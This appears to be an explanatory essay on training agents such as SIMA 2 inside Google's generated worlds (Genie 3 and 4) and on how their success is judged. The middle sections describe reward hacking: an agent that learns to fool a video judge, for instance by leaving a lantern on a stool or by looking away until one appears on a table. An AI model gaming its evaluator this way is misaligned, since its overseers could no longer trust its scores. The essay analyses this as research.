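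The bigger change in Genie 4 is that a language model now helps decide what happens. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Gemini 3.8 Flash as a guiding agent that watches the frames, plans steps and checks whether they have happened. A Chinese news article, *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (凤凰网, 2026), gives the example of a stove that catches fire. Smoke should follow, then the sprinklers, then people reacting, and a model that only generates the next frames has difficulty keeping these events in order.

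Other companies have similar systems. Runway has released a second world model, GWM Worlds 2, and R&D World describes Oasis, a game that the startup Decart generates with a model trained on Minecraft footage. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Google's Genie team compares the field to language models in 2021 and says that companies can hardly be compared directly.

### Putting a lantern on a table

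Suppose the instruction is "put the lantern on the table". XLand has neither object, but a yellow sphere can stand for the lantern, and a small platform with the only orange floor in the world can stand for the table. The instruction then becomes one predicate, "the yellow sphere is on the orange floor". At every step, the simulator uses the positions of the sphere and the floor to check whether they touch. The reward is 0 while the agent holds the sphere above the platform. It becomes 1 when the sphere lands and stays at 1 until the sphere rolls off or a player takes it.

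This check works the same way wherever the camera points. Its result can still differ from what a person wanted, because a sphere balanced on the platform's edge counts as much as one in the middle, but it doesn't misidentify objects.

In a generated world, the task might begin with the text "a farmhouse kitchen at dusk, with a lantern on the floor beside a wooden table". The agent receives an instruction and the frames, and each of its actions leads to a new frame. The agent may not be able to lift the lantern, since Parker-Holder and Fruchter list a limited range of actions among Genie 3's weaknesses. A researcher could type "the lantern is now on the table", but then the agent would not have moved it.

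Suppose the agent can lift things. It picks up the lantern, turns towards the table and lets go. In the last frame the lantern seems to stand on the table, but it might be on a stool just in front. In XLand, walking round the table would settle the question, because the sphere was in one place all along. In the kitchen, walking round makes the world model generate a new view, which may show either arrangement. The network may well store where the lantern is, and Popular AI points out that nobody outside Google knows enough about Genie 4's internal representation to rule that out. But without a way to read that information, a researcher can judge where the lantern is only from the generated images.

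Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that Genie 3, "like any other environment", has no information about the agent's goal. XLand's physics doesn't either, but its simulator stores the facts that determine whether the goal is met, so a short program can compute the reward. Genie 3 supplies only images.

### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

A person can watch the episode and mark it as a success or a failure. People know what the instruction means, including unstated requirements, such as that the lantern should be upright. But they see only what the camera showed, and they are slow and get tired, so they could have judged only a tiny sample of AdA's centuries of simulated play.

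A learned judge stretches that sample further. In one common method, people watch pairs of clips and choose the better one, and a network learns to give each clip a score R that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^{R(A)} / (e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)})

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the network predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The score then serves as the agent's reward on clips that nobody has watched. But the network can learn a proxy too. If nearly every good clip ended with a warm glow at table height, the network could learn to reward the glow. Its scores would match people's choices on clips like those, just as the CoinRun agents collected the coin while it stayed by the wall.

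A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, can judge success without new examples for each instruction. Researchers can give it a few frames and ask whether the lantern is on the table. This suits generated worlds, where the instruction could be any sentence. But the model may misjudge depth or miss something that happened between the frames. It may also answer "yes" because lanterns in kitchens usually stand on tables. Even a correct "yes" can be misleading if a second lantern was on the table from the start.

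Gemini's role in Genie 4 resembles this last kind of judge, since it checks frames against planned steps, but it does so to keep the scene on course, not to reward an agent. Google wrote in its launch post, quoted in NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4*, that Gemini "monitors and steers the scene" between the user's inputs. If developers also used Gemini to reward an agent, the same model would both steer the kitchen towards an event and judge whether the event had occurred.

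In the robotics demonstration on Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a plan in several steps, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. A caption about a robot putting a lantern on a table might be enough to produce an image of the lantern on the table, however badly the robot moved. Any reward based on that image would then partly reflect the caption instead of the robot's actions.

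Neither the Genie 3 announcement nor the Genie 4 page gives an error rate for a judge in these worlds, so we can't say how often each kind fails. The consequences of a given error rate are easier to work out.

### How a judge's error can become the agent's goal

A judge might approve 95% of real successes and 5% of failures. Early in training, the agent might get the lantern onto the table in 2% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge then rewards 19 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures, so 72% of the rewards go to failures.

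Mistakes in judging success need not ruin training. If 5% of successes and 5% of failures are misjudged at random, an agent with a real success rate of p receives an average reward of 0.05 + 0.9p, so more real success still brings more reward. Training is slower because the signal is noisy.

The danger comes from mistakes by the judge that the agent can cause on purpose. Suppose that leaving the lantern on the stool in front of the table fools the judge 90% of the time. The stool is low and close, so the agent gets the lantern onto it in 80% of attempts, compared with 40% for the table.

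| What the agent tries to do | How often it manages | Approval when it does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the lantern on the table | 40% | 95% | 0.41 |
| Leave it on the stool in front | 80% | 90% | 0.73 |

The average rewards include the 5% of other failures that the judge approves. Training on these rewards favours the stool. If the agent later became perfect at both, the table would earn a slightly higher reward, 0.95 against 0.90, but an agent that always uses the stool gets little practice with the table. If the judge approved both equally often, the table would have no advantage, however skilled the agent became.

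Generating more kitchens helps only if some of them are distinguishing tasks, where the judge can tell the two apart, for example because the camera looks down from above. Choosing tasks by regret could make matters worse, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the reward is correct. With a faulty judge, the tasks with the highest apparent regret could be the ones where an honest agent would gain the most by switching to the stool.

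This failure differs from the one in CoinRun, where the reward was right. The reward here is wrong during training, and an agent that heads for the stool has learned what the judge rewards. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the design objective does not match the ideal one. Both failures can happen in the same agent, and in a generated world an error by the world model can look like either.

An agent could even earn a reward without doing the task if the world model changes the scene on its own. Popular AI collected viewers' comments on Google's Genie 4 footage, in which a second castle appears during a dragon flight, a square tower becomes round, and a motorcyclist gains a helmet although the prompt specified none. These are casual observations of a few clips, not a controlled test. But if a castle can appear this way, a lantern can also appear on a table while the agent faces the wall. A judge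 that saw only the final frame would see the lantern on the table and approve, so an agent could learn to look away and back until the lantern turned up. Showing the judge the whole episode would help, because the judge could then require the lantern to stay in view all the way to the table.

### What stays the same in generated worlds

Researchers could read XLand's rules and list what never varied. Nobody wrote rules for Genie, so researchers can only find what never varies by observing what it generates.

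Some regularities in generated worlds come from the training video. When Bruce and colleagues started Genie from sketches and photographs that looked nothing like its training data, it still produced game-like behaviour. An agent trained only in those worlds could safely assume that every place works like a platform game. In one of the Genie 2 outtakes that Parker-Holder and colleagues published, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing. In another, a character does parkour instead of snowboarding, which might mean that running figures were much more common than snowboarders in the training video. Single clips can't show how strong these tendencies are. Game footage also probably shows more successes than failures, since people tend to record play that goes well. If so, a model may learn that doors open for whoever walks up to them, and an agent trained inside it would have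 little reason to learn what to do when a door is locked.

Memory is another recurring requirement. As Popular AI notes, a game engine stores the fact that a door is locked, so the door stays locked until something changes it. A world model has to predict the locked door again each time it comes into view. At 24 frames a second, a two-minute run has 2,880 frames. If each frame had the same independent chance of spoiling some detail, that chance could be no more than about 1 in 27,000 for the detail to survive in 90% of runs. Real errors aren't independent, but the figure suggests how reliable each frame must be. Google DeepMind acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift in Genie 4, more noticeably in longer runs, but gives no rate.

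In a generated world, things may not last once they are out of the agent's sight, so an agent could learn that turning away for long enough sometimes makes an obstacle disappear. In XLand, every object persisted, so the agent could rely on finding the yellow sphere where it had left it. Tasks that depend on something that happened ten minutes ago can't appear in training in a generated world, because the world doesn't last that long.

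The physics is only roughly right. Rivas and colleagues warned users of the prototype that its worlds might not always follow real-world physics. Google says Genie 4 is better at collisions and moving cloth, but Popular AI found no reproducible benchmark in the launch material that compares its predictions with measured motion. A watermelon that bursts convincingly once doesn't show that weight and force behave consistently over hundreds of attempts. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* infers that an agent may become very good at solving problems that exist only in the simulation. AdA could discover its hidden rules because each one held for a whole task, but there is no rule to discover when a generated lantern falls through a table once and rests on it the next time.

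Generated worlds vary many things that XLand kept fixed, including materials, lighting, buildings and weather. Typed events could also let researchers break a regularity on purpose. They could train an agent to fetch a lantern that always stands by the door, then type a sentence that moves it to a shelf, as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. Parker-Holder and Fruchter suggest a similar use of events, to give agents "what if" situations that prepare them for the unexpected. The researcher still has to think of the regularity, and the judge has to recognise the lantern in its new place. Google DeepMind also reports that details in Genie 4's worlds drift more after several complex edits.

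## What have agents shown inside generated worlds?

Agents have followed short instructions in worlds generated by Genie 2 and Genie 3, usually by walking to something nearby. Most of the published evidence is video clips without success rates. Google DeepMind has also trained an agent inside Genie 3, but measured its progress with scores from the same Gemini-based judge that provided its rewards. The agents, SIMA and SIMA 2, had learned from recordings of people playing video games before they entered a generated world, and SIMA 2 is built from a Gemini model. This makes it hard to tell how much of their success comes from the variety of their training.

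### Copying people at play

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) in March 2024. The agent sees a game's screen and a typed instruction, such as "go to your ship", and responds with key presses and mouse movements. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) explain that it learned mainly by imitation, predicting what the player did next at each moment of recorded play. The recordings came from more than ten 3D environments, including commercial games such as Valheim, No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3. In some sessions, one person gave instructions while another played. The researchers focused on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out.

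An agent trained to imitate people can do well without reading its instructions. If a kitchen contains a knife, a chopping board and a carrot, people will usually cut the carrot, and the agent may do the same whatever the instruction. To measure this, Abi Raad and colleagues trained a version of SIMA that never received instructions. On a set of No Man's Sky tasks it succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 34% for the full agent and 60% for experienced human players. So habit was enough for some tasks, but the agent needed the instruction to succeed on at least 23% of the set. Stooke and colleagues' ablations of the XLand agent did not include a version that couldn't see its goal.

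SIMA also uses a method called classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the effect of the instruction while the agent is playing. The network scores the possible actions twice, once with the instruction and once without, and then exaggerates the difference:

π_CFG = π(image, instruction) + λ · (π(image, instruction) − π(image, no instruction))

Here π stands for the scores that determine how likely each action is, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose players usually took the left of two doors, but the instruction is to take the right one. The invented scores below show what happens with λ = 1.

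| Action | Score without the instruction | Score with it | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Without the correction, the agent would go right only 38% of the time, because the instruction weakens the habit but doesn't overcome it. With the correction, it would go right 73% of the time. In three research environments, SIMA did noticeably worse without guidance, though still better than the version that had no instructions. This suggests that the habits it had copied from players often conflicted with its instructions.

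Abi Raad and colleagues found that SIMA, which trained on several games, did 67% better on average than specialist agents that each learned to act from recordings of a single environment. They also trained agents on all the environments but one and tested them on the one left out. These agents could still walk down a hill or pick up an object by its colour, partly because the left mouse button grabs things in most games, but they lacked skills that only the left-out game required. In Goat Simulator 3, the agent that had not trained on the game did about as well as the specialist. This was the cleanest comparison, because the researchers had not tuned the network's pretrained vision components on that game either.

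The comparison supports training on a variety of games, but an agent that learns from every game also has more recordings to learn from than a specialist does. A fairer test would train both agents on the same number of hours of recorded play.

### A Gemini model that plays

Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (*SIMA 2*, 2025) built the SIMA 2 agent by training Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast language model, on a mixture of recorded play and ordinary Gemini training data. The model writes its actions as text, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. A larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small selection of the recordings so that SIMA 2 could learn to explain what it was doing.

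The researchers then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success could be checked automatically. For many of these tasks, people explored a starting point in a game and suggested several things to do there. The same scene could therefore come with different instructions, so an agent that ignored them would earn less reward, as in XLand. Some tasks also gave extra rewards meant to improve instruction-following.

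In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 completed 65% of test tasks, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for experienced human players (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Time limits as short as three seconds made some of the players fail tasks they could have finished. SIMA 2 came closest to the players at interacting with the environment and managing objects, and was further behind at combat and gathering resources.

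Both the language model and the gameplay training were important to SIMA 2's performance. Without the gameplay training, Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. A model that interprets "chop down the tree" correctly may still be unable to do it with a mouse. Gemini's contribution is clearest in instructions that weren't in the gameplay recordings. SIMA 2 interpreted "the house colored like a ripe tomato" as the red house. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay data was in English, and it chopped down a tree in response to emojis of an axe and a tree.

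Learning to play made Gemini worse at some other tasks. After both stages of training, its scores fell by 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on difficult science questions, relative to its original scores. Bolton and colleagues call these losses minor. The losses in mathematics and science seem substantial to me, although playing a game rarely requires either.

### Games that SIMA 2 had never played

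SIMA 2's most informative tests used two games kept out of its training, ASKA (a Viking survival game) and Minecraft (through the MineDojo task set). SIMA 2 beat the first SIMA by more than 10 percentage points in each. In MineDojo, the first SIMA completed only two kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories.

Counting categories can make an agent look more reliable than it is, as can the participation metric in XLand. Each MineDojo task had 15 starting configurations. If one success in 15 attempts is enough for a category to count, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 54% chance of getting credit.

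Bolton and colleagues also tested people who played video games but had never played these two. On their first attempts, they succeeded on about 19% of 16 sampled MineDojo tasks and 32% of 25 sampled ASKA tasks. The researchers counted only first attempts because people learned a new game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. They conclude that SIMA 2 initially generalizes almost as well as a human newcomer, but they caution against reading too much into the comparison. People more often ran out of time, whereas SIMA 2 tended to explore badly.

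Minecraft was also less new to SIMA 2 than the word "held-out" suggests, because Gemini's training data probably included a lot about it. ASKA is a stronger test of generalization, since it has been on sale only since June 2024. Told to find a campfire in ASKA, the first SIMA struggled, although it had encountered campfires in other games. SIMA 2 noticed one in the distance, wrote that it might be a campfire and went to look, so it hadn't simply learned to look for one particular image of a campfire. But Gemini's training data presumably included many kinds of campfire, so we can't attribute this to the variety of SIMA 2's games.

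### Clips from Genie's worlds

The tests in generated worlds are much less thorough. In their Genie 2 announcement, Parker-Holder and colleagues showed a SIMA agent in two worlds, each generated from a single image. In the first, the agent stood in a forest between a house with a red door and one with a blue door. In the second, it played a knight facing three archways. The clips came with seven short instructions, such as "Open the blue door", "Go up the stairs" and "Go where the plants are".

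These small tests paired the same scene with instructions for each door and each archway, so an agent that favoured one direction would have failed some of them. An agent choosing at random would have gone the right way in all five cases with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/108. The five successes would be strong evidence of instruction-following if these were the only attempts, but Parker-Holder and colleagues don't say how many there were. The other two instructions, to turn around and to go behind the house, tested whether Genie 2 kept the scene consistent.

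Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave a newer SIMA agent several goals in each of a set of worlds generated by Genie 3, and the agent pursued them with navigation actions. They published examples but no success rates. Bolton and colleagues later ran what they describe as a qualitative test of SIMA 2 in a range of realistic-looking city and nature scenes from Genie 3, and judged that it performed well, particularly at navigation. Google DeepMind wrote in its November 2025 announcement, *SIMA 2*, that the agent could orient itself sensibly and take meaningful actions towards goals. None of these tests involved training the agent in a generated world.

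| Test | Worlds | Instructions | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA in Genie 2, December 2024 | Two | Seven: doors, archways, turning round, going behind a house | Clips |
| SIMA in Genie 3, August 2025 | Several, number not stated | A set of navigation goals in each | Clips |
| SIMA 2 in Genie 3, no training there | A range of city and nature scenes | Mostly navigation | The researchers' own description and selected examples |
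| SIMA 2 after training in Genie 3 | City scenes for training, nature scenes for testing | Mostly navigation | Scores from a Gemini-based judge |

Unlike the first three tests, the last involved training in the generated worlds.

### Practising without people

SIMA 2 can improve by training on its own scored attempts at tasks, with the help of two other Gemini models. The task setter looks at the current scene and proposes something the agent could probably do there. After the agent tries it, the judge watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100 for completing the task without unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. Bolton and colleagues wrote the judge's instructions so that its scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of videos.

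They first tried the loop in ASKA, an ordinary game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds, it passed the threshold of 50 on every task, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for several hours. It learned to find a rain collector and put out a campfire.

The judge that trained SIMA 2 also produced these scores, so some of the gain could come from learning what the judge scores highly. This also weakens the comparison with people. The judge penalizes unnecessary actions, so a person who completes the task but wanders on the way may score below an agent trained to be direct.

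A second experiment in ASKA gives better evidence of real improvement, because its result doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. SIMA 2 practised tasks that the task setter chose, with extra attention to its weak skills, such as using ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu. Afterwards, it followed a person's instructions through the game and built a shelter within an hour. The earlier versions made much less progress, though the person's instructions may also have contributed to the result.

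The researchers then ran the loop in Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised finding things in city scenes, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. The trained agent also beat the original on most tasks in nature scenes it had not practised in, where one task was to reach a red mushroom. Bolton and colleagues call this a first, preliminary example of an agent learning inside such a general world model.

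The 25-point rise could have come from SIMA 2 getting better at steering in Genie 3, at recognising what it was looking for, or at producing videos that the judge scored highly. An agent that already reached the mushroom could also gain points by taking a straighter route.

The models in the loop may share mistakes because they are all versions of Gemini. If SIMA 2 mistakes a red flowerpot for a red mushroom, the judge might do the same and give the attempt a high score. The task setter uses the judge's scores to find weak skills, so it would have no reason to set that task again. A person could check a sample of the highest-scoring videos, but Bolton and colleagues don't report doing so for the Genie 3 experiment.

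The split between cities and nature changed the surroundings and the objects, but the agent's task was still mostly to find something and go to it. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of a wider range of goals, and neither did the comparison of AdA's task pools.

### Does success carry over to other worlds?

In 2024, Abi Raad and colleagues wrote that training agents inside learned simulations was hard to scale to many visually complex environments that have to stay consistent for a long time. SIMA therefore used parts of a video-prediction model to help it see, but did not practise in videos that the model generated. Genie 3 has since made such practice possible for short tasks. Bolton and colleagues tested the agent trained this way only in other Genie 3 worlds, so we don't know whether it also got better at ASKA or Minecraft.

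Parker-Holder and Fruchter suggest that researchers could use Genie 3 to evaluate agents and find their weaknesses. This would work if agents that do better in generated worlds also do better elsewhere, but neither they nor Bolton and colleagues publish a comparison of agents' performance in the two settings. Researchers could make this comparison with the game ASKA by starting Genie 3 worlds from its screenshots, giving several versions of an agent the same instructions in both, and using ASKA's automatic checks to measure success in the real game.

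Scores in Genie 3 could differ from scores in ASKA and still show which version of an agent is best. Suppose three versions succeed on 20%, 35% and 50% of tasks in ASKA, and on 50%, 60% and 70% in Genie 3. Genie 3 would be too easy, but the third version would still score highest. If a different version scored highest in Genie 3, a researcher who relied on it would choose the wrong agent.

Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University who studies games and AI, gives a reason to expect such failures. Discussing Muse, a Microsoft model that learned to generate gameplay from 100,000 hours of a single game, he warns in NYU Tandon's *Are AI-generated video games really on the horizon?* that "if you move far beyond what's been recorded, simulations generally stop behaving well". Genie 3 can generate many more kinds of place than Muse, so it may have further to go before it breaks down. His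 point matters particularly for training, because an agent that has only copied people will mostly do what people do in recorded play, while one that learns by trial and error will also do strange things and learn to repeat any that earn reward in the generated world.

Togelius was more positive about SIMA 2. According to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he called it an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system to play several games had not succeeded. He also described playing in real time from the screen alone as "hard mode". The first SIMA's lead over its single-game specialists suggests that an agent can benefit from learning several games together. But the specialists were weak too, so the lead doesn't show that the agent plays any of them well.

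Togelius was open-minded about using SIMA 2 for robots, but said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games". He may have meant that it is easier because the same physics applies everywhere, while each game has its own rules and menus, and harder because a robot can't restart after a bad mistake. Google DeepMind describes navigation, tool use and working with others as building blocks for future robots, and Bolton and colleagues treat SIMA 2's behaviour in realistic Genie 3 scenes as a proof of concept. Neither reports a test on a robot, so Togelius's reservation still applies.

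### An instruction against a habit

SIMA 2's tests show that it can often work out what an instruction means and carry it out. To learn whether it would still follow an instruction that conflicted with a habit from training, researchers need tasks where the instruction and the habit lead to different actions. Several of the published tests come close to this.

In some of SIMA's research environments, the agent failed immediately if it touched a distracting object. In others, a new instruction interrupted the one it was following, much like the change of goal in XLand. Abi Raad and colleagues don't report separate scores for either kind of test. Some of SIMA 2's tests limited how many actions the agent could take after finishing a task, to check that it recognised success. But its training data included players keeping still once a task was done, so it could have learned to stop by copying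 them.

In one demonstration, a user told the agent, "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you". The agent then went left when the user typed "Go right" and stayed on the ground when told to jump. An agent that had only linked the word "right" to the matching key would have failed. However, this system combined SIMA 2 with a separate Gemini Pro model, which watched the game and sent SIMA 2 its instructions. Gemini Pro could have turned "Go right" into "go left", so that SIMA 2 was only following an ordinary instruction. The demonstration therefore shows that the whole system can reason about an odd request, but not that SIMA 2 can override a learned response.

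People's mistakes suggest a better test. Even the experienced No Man's Sky players failed 40% of their tasks, and some failures seemed to come from habit. For example, some players told to recharge a mining beam first opened their spaceship's menu. An agent trained to copy these players could pick up the same habits.

Researchers could test whether an instruction can override a habit of this kind. In Valheim, people who pass a raspberry bush probably tend to pick the berries. A researcher could ask SIMA 2 to walk to a campfire along a path lined with raspberry bushes without picking anything. The game displays text when a player collects something, so a program could count how often the agent picked berries. Repeating the walk with only the instruction "go to the campfire" would show how strong the habit is. If the agent picked berries on both walks, the habit would have overridden the instruction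 not to.

The same test would be harder to interpret in a generated world. The berries could vanish even if the agent never tried to pick them, and a judge watching the video might blame the agent.
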